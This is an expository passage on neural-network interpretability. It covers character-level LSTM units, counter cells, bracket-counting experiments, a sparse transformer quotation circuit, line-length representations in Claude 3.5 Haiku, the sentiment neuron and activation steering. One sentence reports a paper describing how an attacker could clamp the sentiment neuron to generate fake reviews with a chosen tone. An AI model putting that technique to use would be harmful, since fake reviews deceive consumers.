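Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, looked for meaningful units in a one-layer LSTM with 256 units, trained on about six million characters of Wikipedia. They listed the five contexts that produced each unit's most extreme values and judged about 40 units meaningful by eye. One unit responded to closing punctuation. Another responded to stems that often take "-ion" or a variant of it, such as "concentra" and "introdu". Five contexts show only what a unit does at its extremes, so a unit whose top five share a clear pattern can also respond to many other things at moderate values.

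They examined a unit that peaked at the ends of words. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". A unit that predicts a coming space would show a similar pattern, so they correlated this unit's activation with the probability the model gave to a space as the next character. The correlation was only 0.08, and they concluded that the unit more likely marks the end of a familiar string.

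Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, ruled out the space explanation by deleting all spaces from the training text. They trained character models on English, German and Italian Wikipedia, took 10,000 positions, half of them at word ends, and computed each unit's correlation with a variable that was 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere. The highest correlations in the LSTMs were 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian. By chance, the best of several thousand unrelated units would reach only about 0.04 on a sample of that size. An early version of their analysis missed these units because it considered only correlations above 0.70, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

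They then used 1,000 characters to set a threshold on the best unit's value, and tested how well it identified word ends in a million others. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the full hidden layer. In ordinary text, the single LSTM unit had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86 to 88 out of 100, compared with 92 to 93 for the full layer. In a harder test, with balanced classes and no words shared between training and test, the single unit's accuracy was 77.5 per cent in English and 75.5 in Italian, compared with 90.0 and 82.9 for the full layer. In German, the unit did slightly better than the full layer, at 80.8 compared with 79.7. One unit therefore carries much of the information about word ends, but in English and Italian the other units add to it.

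The errors show that "word boundary" is not quite the right name. The German unit often failed to mark a boundary inside "bis zu" ("up to"), which works as a single expression, and often marked one after "haupt" ("main") inside compounds. The English unit marked one after "but" in the surname Buttrich. Hahn and Baroni conclude that these units track salient linguistic boundaries at several levels. The units may instead track uncertainty about the next character, which also rises when a word could end. Elman's letter network made its largest errors at such points. Neither study compared the units with the model's overall uncertainty or ablated them.

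Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019), in *Character Eyes*, scored every unit instead of inspecting units by eye. They trained networks to label words with their part of speech in 24 languages, then measured how much each character-level unit's average absolute activation over a word reveals about the word's part of speech. The scores summed to 58.1 over the 128 units for Coptic and 16.0 for English. This method covers units with no visible pattern, but it can only find properties for which the analyst already has labels.

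### Tracing how a model closes a quotation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced the weights that a model uses to close a quotation. Their models were small transformers trained on Python code, with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. Transformers use attention heads to look back over the text, rather than carrying a hidden state forward from one step to the next. A head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies in the values from the positions that match best.

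In this task, the model must predict the token that correctly closes a string opened with `("` or `('`. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could do this with every other component fixed at its average activation. They found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotes by activating positively on both opening tokens, and another records the type of quote by activating positively on `("` and negatively on `('`. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening token and copies its type to the current position. The sign of the copied value determines which closing token the model predicts.

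The circuit's output looks much like the 2015 quote cell. On text from the whole training distribution, one of its nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. Coloured text could have revealed this node, but not which tokens set its value, through which weights, or whether the prediction depended on it. Gao and colleagues tested that dependence by ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. For the LSTM quote cell, we do not know whether the weights resemble the hand-built design or the alternative in which the forget gate stays open.

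Knowing the mechanism also made errors predictable. In a related circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Longer text should dilute that average, and the model did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Similarly capable models with ordinary, dense weights made the same mistake.

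The quotation task is narrower than what the LSTM cell appears to do. Every prompt stops where the string ends, so the model only has to choose the type of closing mark, and the circuit does not explain how the model predicts when to close the string. Fixing components at their averages is also a weaker test than replacing them with values from other texts. Gao and colleagues found the second test much harder to pass. They examined by hand three circuits that they chose because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

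This kind of tracing would be much harder in the 2015 networks. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, while a single cell in an upper layer of the best *War and Peace* LSTM has around 1,900 incoming weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a recognisable role, far more than in dense ones. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

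Gao and colleagues partly bridged this gap by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, and mapped that change back into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote then rose steeply.

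## Testing whether a cell counts line length or bracket depth

The activation of the line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found falls steadily from one newline to the next, as a counter's would. A cell whose activation was set by each newline and then slowly decayed would look much the same in text coloured by activation. To tell the two apart, we need to know exactly what a counting cell does and where it would fail.

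### A counter cell

An LSTM cell can count because its update rule, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$, adds to the previous cell state. If the forget gate $f_t$ stays near 1, and at each counted symbol the input gate $i_t$ is near 1 and the candidate $g_t$ is +1 or −1, then $c_t \approx c_{t-1} \pm 1$. At other symbols the input gate is near 0, so the count stays about the same. Closing both gates resets it to 0.

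To count open brackets, let $a$ be 1 when the character is "(" and $b$ be 1 when it is ")", and otherwise 0. Set

$$f = \sigma(10), \qquad i = \sigma(-10 + 20a + 20b), \qquad g = \tanh(10a - 10b), \qquad o \approx 1$$

The cell starts at 0 and receives the string `(()())`:

| Character | Candidate | c after | h after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| ( | +1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| ) | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |
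| ( | +1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| ) | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| ) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A closing bracket is allowed whenever $c$ is above 0. Since $h$ is then at least 0.76, the output layer can predict whether one is allowed using only a threshold between 0 and 0.76.

Larger counts are harder to read from $h$. At a count of 3, $h$ is 0.995, at 4 it is 0.9993, and from about 10 upwards 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The cell still holds the right number, but the rest of the network can distinguish only whether it is zero, one or two, or more. A line counter with steps of 1 would therefore be of little use for predicting a newline after 70 characters. Counting down from 70 would not work either, because the candidate never exceeds 1 and so cannot add 70 to the cell in one step. One workable design resets the cell to +1 at the newline and lowers it by about 0.03 per character. That would look like Karpathy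 and colleagues' cell, but it needs a gate or candidate to hold a precise value between its extremes.

### Why a bounded state loses count

In theory, even a simple recurrent network can do any computation, including counting without limit, if its state has infinite precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that this result depends on storing more and more digits in one number. The standard construction stores a stack in a single unit, and 32-bit arithmetic runs out of precision after roughly 15 items.

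A unit in a simple recurrent network can add, but tanh squashes the total at every step. Suppose a unit starts at 0 and computes $\tanh(h+1)$ on an opening bracket and $\tanh(h-1)$ on a closing one. Five opening brackets give 0.76, 0.943, 0.960, 0.9611 and 0.9612. One closing bracket then takes the unit to −0.04, almost its starting value, although four brackets are still open. Smaller weights let the unit count over a wider range, but a long enough input still exceeds it. Simple recurrent networks can also count by oscillating between values, but limited precision restricts this method too.

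A GRU's new state is $(1-z)h + z\tilde h$, so it can add something only by shrinking the old value, and the state stays between −1 and 1. It could count by halving its state at each item, but this requires $z$ to stay at exactly 0.5. Since the GRU can't reverse the halving, counting down would need a second unit. An LSTM whose input gate is fixed at $1-f$ can't count without limit in one cell either, because its state is bounded in the same way. In the standard LSTM, counting needs gates that are fully open or shut, which training can easily reach and keep.

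Weiss and colleagues tested this with LSTMs and GRUs of ten units. They first trained the networks to recognise $a^nb^n$, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with $n$ up to 100. One counter is enough for this task. The LSTM generalised well up to $n = 256$. The GRU failed within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many whenever $n$ was above 38.

The second task, $a^nb^nc^n$, needs two counters. Each a raises the first, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. The LSTM, trained up to $n = 50$, was reliable up to $n = 100$, and plots of its cell state showed two cells acting as the counters. The GRU wrongly accepted a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and its plots showed no clear counters. On 1,000 random strings that were valid or nearly valid, the LSTMs scored 100 per cent on the first task and 98.6 per cent on the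 second, while the GRUs scored 87.0 and 86.9 per cent.

The LSTM's gates were not quite saturated, so each step was slightly off. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's, it stands at 1 instead of 0, and one more b brings it almost to 0. The trained LSTM made this kind of error beyond $n = 256$, where it began rejecting correct strings and accepting those with one extra b.

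### One kind of bracket, shuffled brackets and nested brackets

In $a^nb^n$ the count rises and then falls, whereas in code it can switch between rising and falling at any point. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small networks on bracket strings of up to 50 characters. At each step the network had to predict every character that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The table shows the median accuracy of ten runs, in per cent, on new strings of up to 50 characters and on strings of 52 to 100 characters.

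| Task | Simple network, short / long | GRU, short / long | LSTM, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 41.9 / 7.2 | 100 / 84.4 | 100 / 100 |
| Two kinds, shuffled | 55.4 / 2.8 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 100 / 99.4 |
| Six kinds, shuffled | 41.4 / 0.2 | 99.8 / 85.1 | 100 / 98.1 |
| Two kinds, nested | 12.2 / 0.01 | 25.1 / 0.05 | 31.3 / 0.2 |

In the shuffled tasks, each kind of bracket must balance on its own, so `([)]` is allowed and one counter per kind is enough. In the nested task, `([)]` is an error because the last bracket opened must close first. Only `]` can close after `([`, and only `)` can close after `[(`. Two counters hold the same values in both cases, because each string leaves one bracket of each kind open, so the network needs a stack, a memory that preserves order.

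Extra counters help only up to a limited nesting depth. After $m$ symbols, $k$ counters that each change by at most 1 per step can hold at most $(2m+1)^k$ combinations of values. Two counters can hold at most 441 combinations after ten symbols, but ten opening brackets of two kinds can come in 1,024 orders, each with its own correct closing sequence. The number of orders doubles with every further bracket, so it eventually exceeds the number of combinations that any fixed set of counters can hold. Weiss and colleagues use this argument to show that counters can't recognise palindromes.

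The LSTMs in the nested task had four units, so a larger LSTM might still handle a few levels of nesting. An easier version of the task can also hide the failure. When Suzgun and colleagues had a four-unit LSTM predict only the last closing bracket of a nested string, it reached perfect accuracy, but its cell states suggested some complicated form of counting instead of a stack.

They also plotted the cell states of an eight-unit LSTM on sequences that shuffled together six kinds of bracket. Six cells each tracked the depth of one kind, changing in even steps. Their single-unit LSTM is stronger evidence that a network uses such a cell, because it learned the one-bracket task and had no other cell to store the count.

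Some units in these networks counted the length of the whole string, and Suzgun and colleagues note that Shi, Knight and Yuret had observed length counting in LSTM translation models in 2016. Such a unit could keep the probability of ending the sentence low until the translation is long enough. But the most probable translation isn't always a sensible length. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) cites a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that, for up to half of the sentences in one task, the most probable output was empty.

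### Testing a suspected counter

The first step is to run the network on text where the true count $n$ is known, record the cell state $c$ before the tanh, and fit a straight line, $c \approx \alpha n + \beta$. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in $c$ that the line explains. A cell that leaks can still have a high $R^2$. For example, if a cell adds 1 at each character but has a forget gate of 0.99, the fit over lines of up to 70 characters has an $R^2$ of 0.99. At 200 characters, the line predicts a value of 146, but the cell is at 87 and can never pass 100.

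Testing a cell on lengths well beyond those in training helps show whether it is counting. A true counter keeps the same slope, perhaps with a small steady drift, while a leaky cell flattens out and a bounded unit stops changing. Recovering an exact count from the cell requires an error below half a step, and a network can have a very high $R^2$ over a wide range without being that accurate.

The count also has to be separated from other quantities that rise with it. In $a^nb^n$, the number of a's is the same as the position in the string. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, separated the two in some of their training data by inserting filler symbols that the network had to ignore. The analyst can put letters between the brackets when testing for bracket depth, and varying word length when testing for line length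 helps to separate a count of characters from a count of words.

The last step is to change the count inside the network. If adding 1 to a bracket cell makes the network predict one more closing bracket, the network uses the cell as a counter. Grant and colleagues did a more general version of this with LSTMs, GRUs and transformers. Each network received 1 to 20 symbols and had to produce the same number of response symbols, then stop. The researchers learned a rotation of the hidden state, $z = Qh$, and copied a few coordinates of $z$ from one run into another. If those coordinates hold the count, the network should then stop according to the copied count.

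By this test, the recurrent networks kept a single count that rose during the first phase and fell during the second. The count lay in a subspace, a set of directions across many units, rather than in one unit. The test's success varied with the type of network, its size and details of the task, and it sometimes failed. GRUs passed the 99 per cent accuracy threshold that the researchers required before analysis, which fits Weiss and colleagues' view that a GRU can count up to some limit.

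### Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A transformer that breaks lines at a fixed width has to solve much the same problem as the 2015 LSTM, but it also has to add up the lengths of its input tokens, which are words or pieces of words with no character count attached. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the newlines from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted newlines in the right places.

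A linear probe on the residual stream after one of the first layers predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The residual stream is the vector at each token that every layer reads and adds to. The average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95 per cent of their variance. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction, like a counter cell, because a linear probe can also predict position along such a curve well.

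Even an $R^2$ of 0.985 leaves sizeable errors for a task where a single character can decide whether the next word fits. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters. A separate set of classifiers, one for each count, also had a root mean squared error of 5.

Ten features cover the curve, out of ten million learned by a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count grows. The features resemble place cells in animals' brains, which respond to particular locations. An analyst who looked at only one of them would see it switch on around the middle of a line and might not guess that it is part of a count.

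Gurnee and colleagues then removed the six-dimensional subspace from the activations of one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. They also edited the count in a prompt with a line width of 50. The last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

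This is a fuller test than any reported for a line-length cell in the LSTM studies above. The researchers first tried probes and interventions with little success, partly because they were probing for a single direction. They credit the sparse features with showing them which quantities to look for and where.

### Replications in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. Newline accuracy ranged from 12 to 20 per cent for the GPT-2 models and from 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 63.8 per cent and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored only 19.7. They suggest that the formatting of the training text matters more.

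T-Tech's probes did worse than the one in Haiku. The best $R^2$ was 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.852 for Qwen3-8B and 0.363 for GPT-2, and the best layer was never one of the first two. In the stronger models the average vectors again formed a smooth curve, but three components captured at least 94 per cent of the variance. Sparse autoencoder features peaked at positions all along the line, as in Haiku.

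With counts spread evenly up to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters. Yet Gemma-2-9B placed 78 per cent of newlines correctly, so it must contain more precise information than a straight-line fit recovers. Every line was 150 characters wide, so the number of characters so far also fixed the number remaining, and the curve could represent either. The study made no interventions, so its evidence that the models use the curve is weaker than the evidence for Haiku.

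The same kind of curve may not appear for every count. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. Clean curves with features along them appeared when the token itself revealed the value. When the task required combining information from several positions, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent.

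### Accumulating and recounting

A recurrent network can't look back at earlier text, so it has to compute each new count from the current count and the new symbol. An LSTM's cell state $c$ makes this easy, because adding 1 is the same operation at every count and $c$ has no upper limit. One cell is enough to keep the count, but an error at any step stays in the total.

A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so it doesn't need a running total. The shallow transformers that Grant and colleagues trained effectively assigned +1 to each symbol in the first phase and −1 to each response, and recomputed the sum at every step. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer with too few attention layers must work this way. A deeper one could reuse earlier results, and Haiku does so to some extent.

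In Haiku's first layer, several attention heads each make a rough estimate of the line length. A head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output combines the number of tokens with a correction for whether they are long or short. Each head contributes a nearly straight line in the residual stream, and these sum to a curve. Five heads together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the next layer refined this estimate, raising the $R^2$ to 0.97 for eleven heads.

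The curve also suits the transformer's later steps. If the model placed 150 counts along one direction with clear gaps between them, the largest vectors would have to be far longer than the smallest, and its normalisation steps would undo much of the difference. The model also has to compare the count with the line width, which attention does by taking products. In one dimension, the product of count and width just grows as either grows, but in several dimensions an attention head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the product is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

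An LSTM that counts brackets only needs to detect whether its total is zero, so that reason for using a curve doesn't apply. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the counting LSTMs in Weiss and colleagues' and Suzgun and colleagues' studies had at most ten units, while Haiku is a large commercial model that handles counts up to 150. A large LSTM trained on wrapped text might also spread its count over several units.

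The LSTM's count drifts as the string gets longer, while Haiku's count depends on the heads finding the right place to start. Gurnee and colleagues disrupted this by inserting "@@" into the text, which marks the start of a section in files listing code changes. Some heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

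## Finding a unit that predicts a label: the sentiment neuron

An analyst can check whether a unit tracks open brackets by counting the brackets in the text. Testing a unit for sentiment requires labels, because whether a review is favourable is a matter of human judgement. With labels, an analyst can use a classifier to find relevant units instead of searching by eye, as Karpathy and colleagues did. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used this method in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* to find what became known as the sentiment neuron.

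### Searching with a sparse classifier

The analyst runs the trained model over each labelled review and saves the cell state after the last character. Radford and colleagues applied tanh to it, so each review became a vector $x$ of 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. They replaced newlines inside reviews with spaces because the training text used newlines to separate reviews, and a newline in the middle could have made the model reset its state.

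The analyst then fits a logistic regression, $p(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $y_n$ is the label of review $n$. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights and tends to spread weight over similar units. If two units carry the same signal, splitting a weight of 2 equally between them halves the L2 penalty, from 4 to 2, but leaves the L1 penalty at 2. The L1 penalty also favours units with wide swings, which need a smaller weight for the same effect.

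If one weight is far larger than the rest, the analyst fits a threshold to that unit alone and tests it on new reviews. This search can only find a local code. If sentiment were spread evenly over 100 units that each added some information, the classifier would have about 100 moderate weights, and no unit would stand out.

### The 2017 model and its scores

Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM, a design by Krause, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. It computes an intermediate vector

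$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) \odot (W_{mh} h_{t-1})$$

and uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ in the equations for the gates and the candidate. Since $x_t$ has a single 1, $W_{mx} x_t$ is a list of multipliers that belongs to the current symbol. Each symbol therefore has its own way of turning the old hidden state into the new one. Krause and colleagues expected this to help a network recover from surprising inputs. The cell update doesn't change, so each unit still has its own value and gates, but its influence on other units now depends on the current symbol.

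The model had one layer of 4,096 units and predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Training made one pass over 82 million Amazon product reviews and took about a month on four graphics processors.

On the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, a classifier on all the units reached 91.8 per cent accuracy. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the L1 classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one fully supervised network and 232 to match the 30-model ensemble, while those systems had trained on 6,920.

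The classifier used surprisingly few units, so Radford and colleagues looked at the individual weights and found that one unit dominated. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, its final values formed two clumps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

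Finding the unit with so few labels is surprising. If the units were independent coin flips, about eight of the 4,096 would match ten labels perfectly by luck, counting those that match with the signs reversed. Agreement with ten labels therefore could not identify the right unit on its own. The sentiment unit's wide range of values probably helped, because a unit that varies more needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller L1 penalty.

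But a high score on IMDB doesn't require much understanding. A classifier that counts sequences of up to three words scored 91.87 per cent, so a unit that only tallied favourable and unfavourable words could do about as well. OpenAI's character-by-character plots of the unit suggest that it does somewhat more. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. A network can hold a running total like this as a position along a line attractor, a line of states that its update rule leaves almost unchanged.

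### Where the unit stops helping

On Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, rising by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew roughly 10,000-fold. With all 598,000 examples, the model reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent achieved by a linear classifier trained on counts of word sequences.

Radford and colleagues suggest that the model missed concepts that matter for businesses but seldom appear in product reviews, such as hospitality and location. They also suspect that a model reading bytes concentrates on the last few sentences of a long review. A linear classifier is also limited to reweighting what the model already computes. If most of the useful signal is in one unit, ten examples may be enough to find it and set its threshold, so more examples would add little.

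The model did worse the further the text was from reviews. It was not clearly better than earlier methods at separating subjective from objective sentences, and it did poorly at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings.

### Clamping the unit

Radford and colleagues next fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. The samples generated at +1 praised hammocks and trousers, while those generated at −1 complained about broken products and wasted money. Every negative sample contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the training data, in which five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

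The effect is visible in the random samples that make up the evidence. The researchers did not report how often the tone matched the setting or compare the result with clamping other units, so the effect's size and specificity are unknown.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes the clamped value as the hidden state, while its classifier read the cell state. Clamping $h$ to +1 or −1 overrides the output gate, so the rest of the network receives a strong sentiment signal even at steps where the gate would normally suppress it. In normal operation, the unit can only approach these values, so the clamp also holds it at the limit of its range.

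*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how an attacker could clamp the sentiment neuron to produce fake reviews with a chosen tone. It also describes how to find the neuron by eye, by plotting the values of the hidden units and looking for one whose values form two groups on several sentiment datasets.

### Removing the unit from the classifier

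Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned the claim that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information. They took the published model and trained classifiers on all its units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They split the data differently from the original, so their scores differ slightly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

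| Classifier's input | SST | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit made little difference to accuracy. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in the test set. Using the unit alone had a larger effect, lowering accuracy especially on short texts. The single unit made about 39 per cent more errors than the full set on SST and about 11 per cent more on IMDB.

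Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained an SST classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 out of 4,096 units has a 2.4 per cent chance of containing that unit, so the result must come from sentiment information elsewhere in the network. The comparison is uneven, though, because each of these classifiers had 100 weights to fit, while the classifier using only the sentiment unit had one.

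They also trained a new model, which again developed a strongly predictive unit, but this time high values meant negative reviews. An earlier reproduction by Nvidia had found the same reversal. Training does not favour either sign, because the weights applied to the unit's value can change sign with it.

Classifiers that used the final cell state were easily misled by words added to the end of a text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to chance. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16 per cent. On IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, one added word had little effect, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced accuracy to 50.30 per cent. When a classifier used each unit's average over the whole text, adding "Wonderful" barely changed its accuracy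 on SST, from 88.03 to 89.13 per cent.

This test used all the units, so it does not measure how easily the sentiment unit alone can be fooled. The result still fits the original paper's description of the unit as an estimate of "local sentiment". A unit that tracks the tone of recent text should respond to a final "Terrible", so its last value is not a reliable measure of the sentiment of the whole review.

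### Sufficient, necessary and used

The two papers appear to disagree partly because "the unit represents sentiment" can mean three things:

- **Sufficient:** a classifier that reads only this unit does about as well as one that reads every unit. This is nearly true on IMDB and less true on short texts.
- **Necessary:** a classifier that reads every other unit does clearly worse. This is false on all four of Donnelly and Roegiest's datasets.
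- **Used:** the language model's own predictions depend on the unit's value. Removing the unit from the classifier's input can't test this.

A unit can be sufficient for predicting a label without being necessary if other units carry the same information. Radford and colleagues' scores show that the sentiment unit held most of the information the classifier could use, but the other units may have held much of it too.

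Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the list of numbers they passed to the classifier. The unit was still intact while the language model read each review, so it could influence the gates and candidates of all the other units at every earlier step. The sentiment information in those units may therefore have come partly from the sentiment unit, and the experiment doesn't show that the network could track sentiment without it.

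Clamping, by contrast, changes the unit inside the running model and shows that the model's output responds to it. But a response to an extreme value held at every step doesn't show how much the model relies on the unit when it processes ordinary text. Ablating the unit while the model processes new reviews would help answer that, but neither paper reports such a test.

### A sentiment direction in transformers

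Transformers have a similar signal, but it lies along a direction that combines many units. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for it in the residual stream of GPT-2, Pythia and other models. They filled short templates of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words. They then found directions by several methods, including splitting the activations at the adjective into two clusters and taking the line between their centres, and using the weights of a logistic regression. These methods gave similar directions.

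An earlier version, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), notes that the directions were not sparse. The researchers expected this because the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and have essentially the same model, so nothing ties a feature to a single coordinate. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates multiply each cell separately, and Radford and colleagues suggested that this might explain why sentiment was concentrated in one unit.

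Tigges and colleagues tested use more directly than the LSTM studies had. They took pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and replaced the activation $h$ in one with

$$h - (d \cdot h)\,d + (d \cdot h')\,d$$

where $d$ is the sentiment direction and $h'$ is the activation at the same place in the other prompt. This swaps the sentiment value and leaves everything else alone. In Pythia-1.4b, the best direction reversed the model's preference between positive and negative answers on 53.5 per cent of SST pairs. Random directions did so on 0.6 per cent.

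The best direction came from a method that searches for the direction that changes the model's output most. The directions from clustering and logistic regression, which separate positive from negative words without using the output, reversed only 14.8 and 16.8 per cent of SST pairs. A direction that predicts sentiment well therefore does not necessarily control the model's answer best.

They also ablated the direction in Pythia-2.8b by replacing the activation's value along it with an average, at every layer and every token. On SST sentences with commas that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and on IMDB reviews it fell from 100 to 57 per cent. Accuracy that starts at 100 per cent cannot rise, but ablating random directions on SST changed it by less than one point.

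Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on SST to 82 per cent. The model had gathered sentiment at punctuation marks, which carry none themselves, and later steps used it. This resembles the sentiment neuron's large change at the end of a sentence, except that a transformer can look back at the comma, while an LSTM has to carry its summary forward.

### Follow-up studies and better controls

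Random directions are a weaker control than they seem, because removing them usually takes away much less of the activation than removing the directions being tested. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions from labelled online comments. They then removed the space these directions span, which has at most seven dimensions, from the activations of two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on classifying tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But in the smaller model the emotion space held 4.66 per cent of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.77 per cent for the random space.

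Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal to match the size of the random one. The extra loss in accuracy shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On SST sentences it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scaled-down removal is mild, taking out only about 40 per cent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20 per cent in the larger. Still, Tigges and colleagues did not match their random directions in this way, so some of the large drop they found may reflect the size of the change rather than its meaning.

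A single direction captures only part of what changes when a text goes from negative to positive. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between positive and negative versions pointed nearly the same way on new events, with a median cosine of at least 0.953. But for an individual pair, that shared direction captured only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

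Both findings can be true because averaging cancels whatever is particular to one pair. Some of the remainder probably comes from differences in wording, but part of it depended consistently on tone and audience. As with the 2017 neuron, a single direction can predict sentiment well even though much related information lies outside it.

### From clamping to activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. Researchers have used it to alter truthfulness, refusals and personality as well as sentiment. Clamping a unit $j$ at a value $v$ is a special case of the same kind of edit:

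$$\text{clamping: } h \leftarrow h + (v - h_j)\,e_j \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Clamping and steering both change the model's output without changing its weights or prompt. Clamping fixes the unit's value so that it no longer responds to the text, whereas steering shifts the value but lets it keep varying with the text. Steering can also use any direction, which is necessary in transformers because their sentiment signal isn't confined to one unit.

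In an earlier version of their paper, Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 much as Radford and colleagues had clamped their LSTM. They started with an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative while staying fairly coherent. They were wary of the method because it can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. The same concern applies to holding an LSTM unit at −1 throughout a review.

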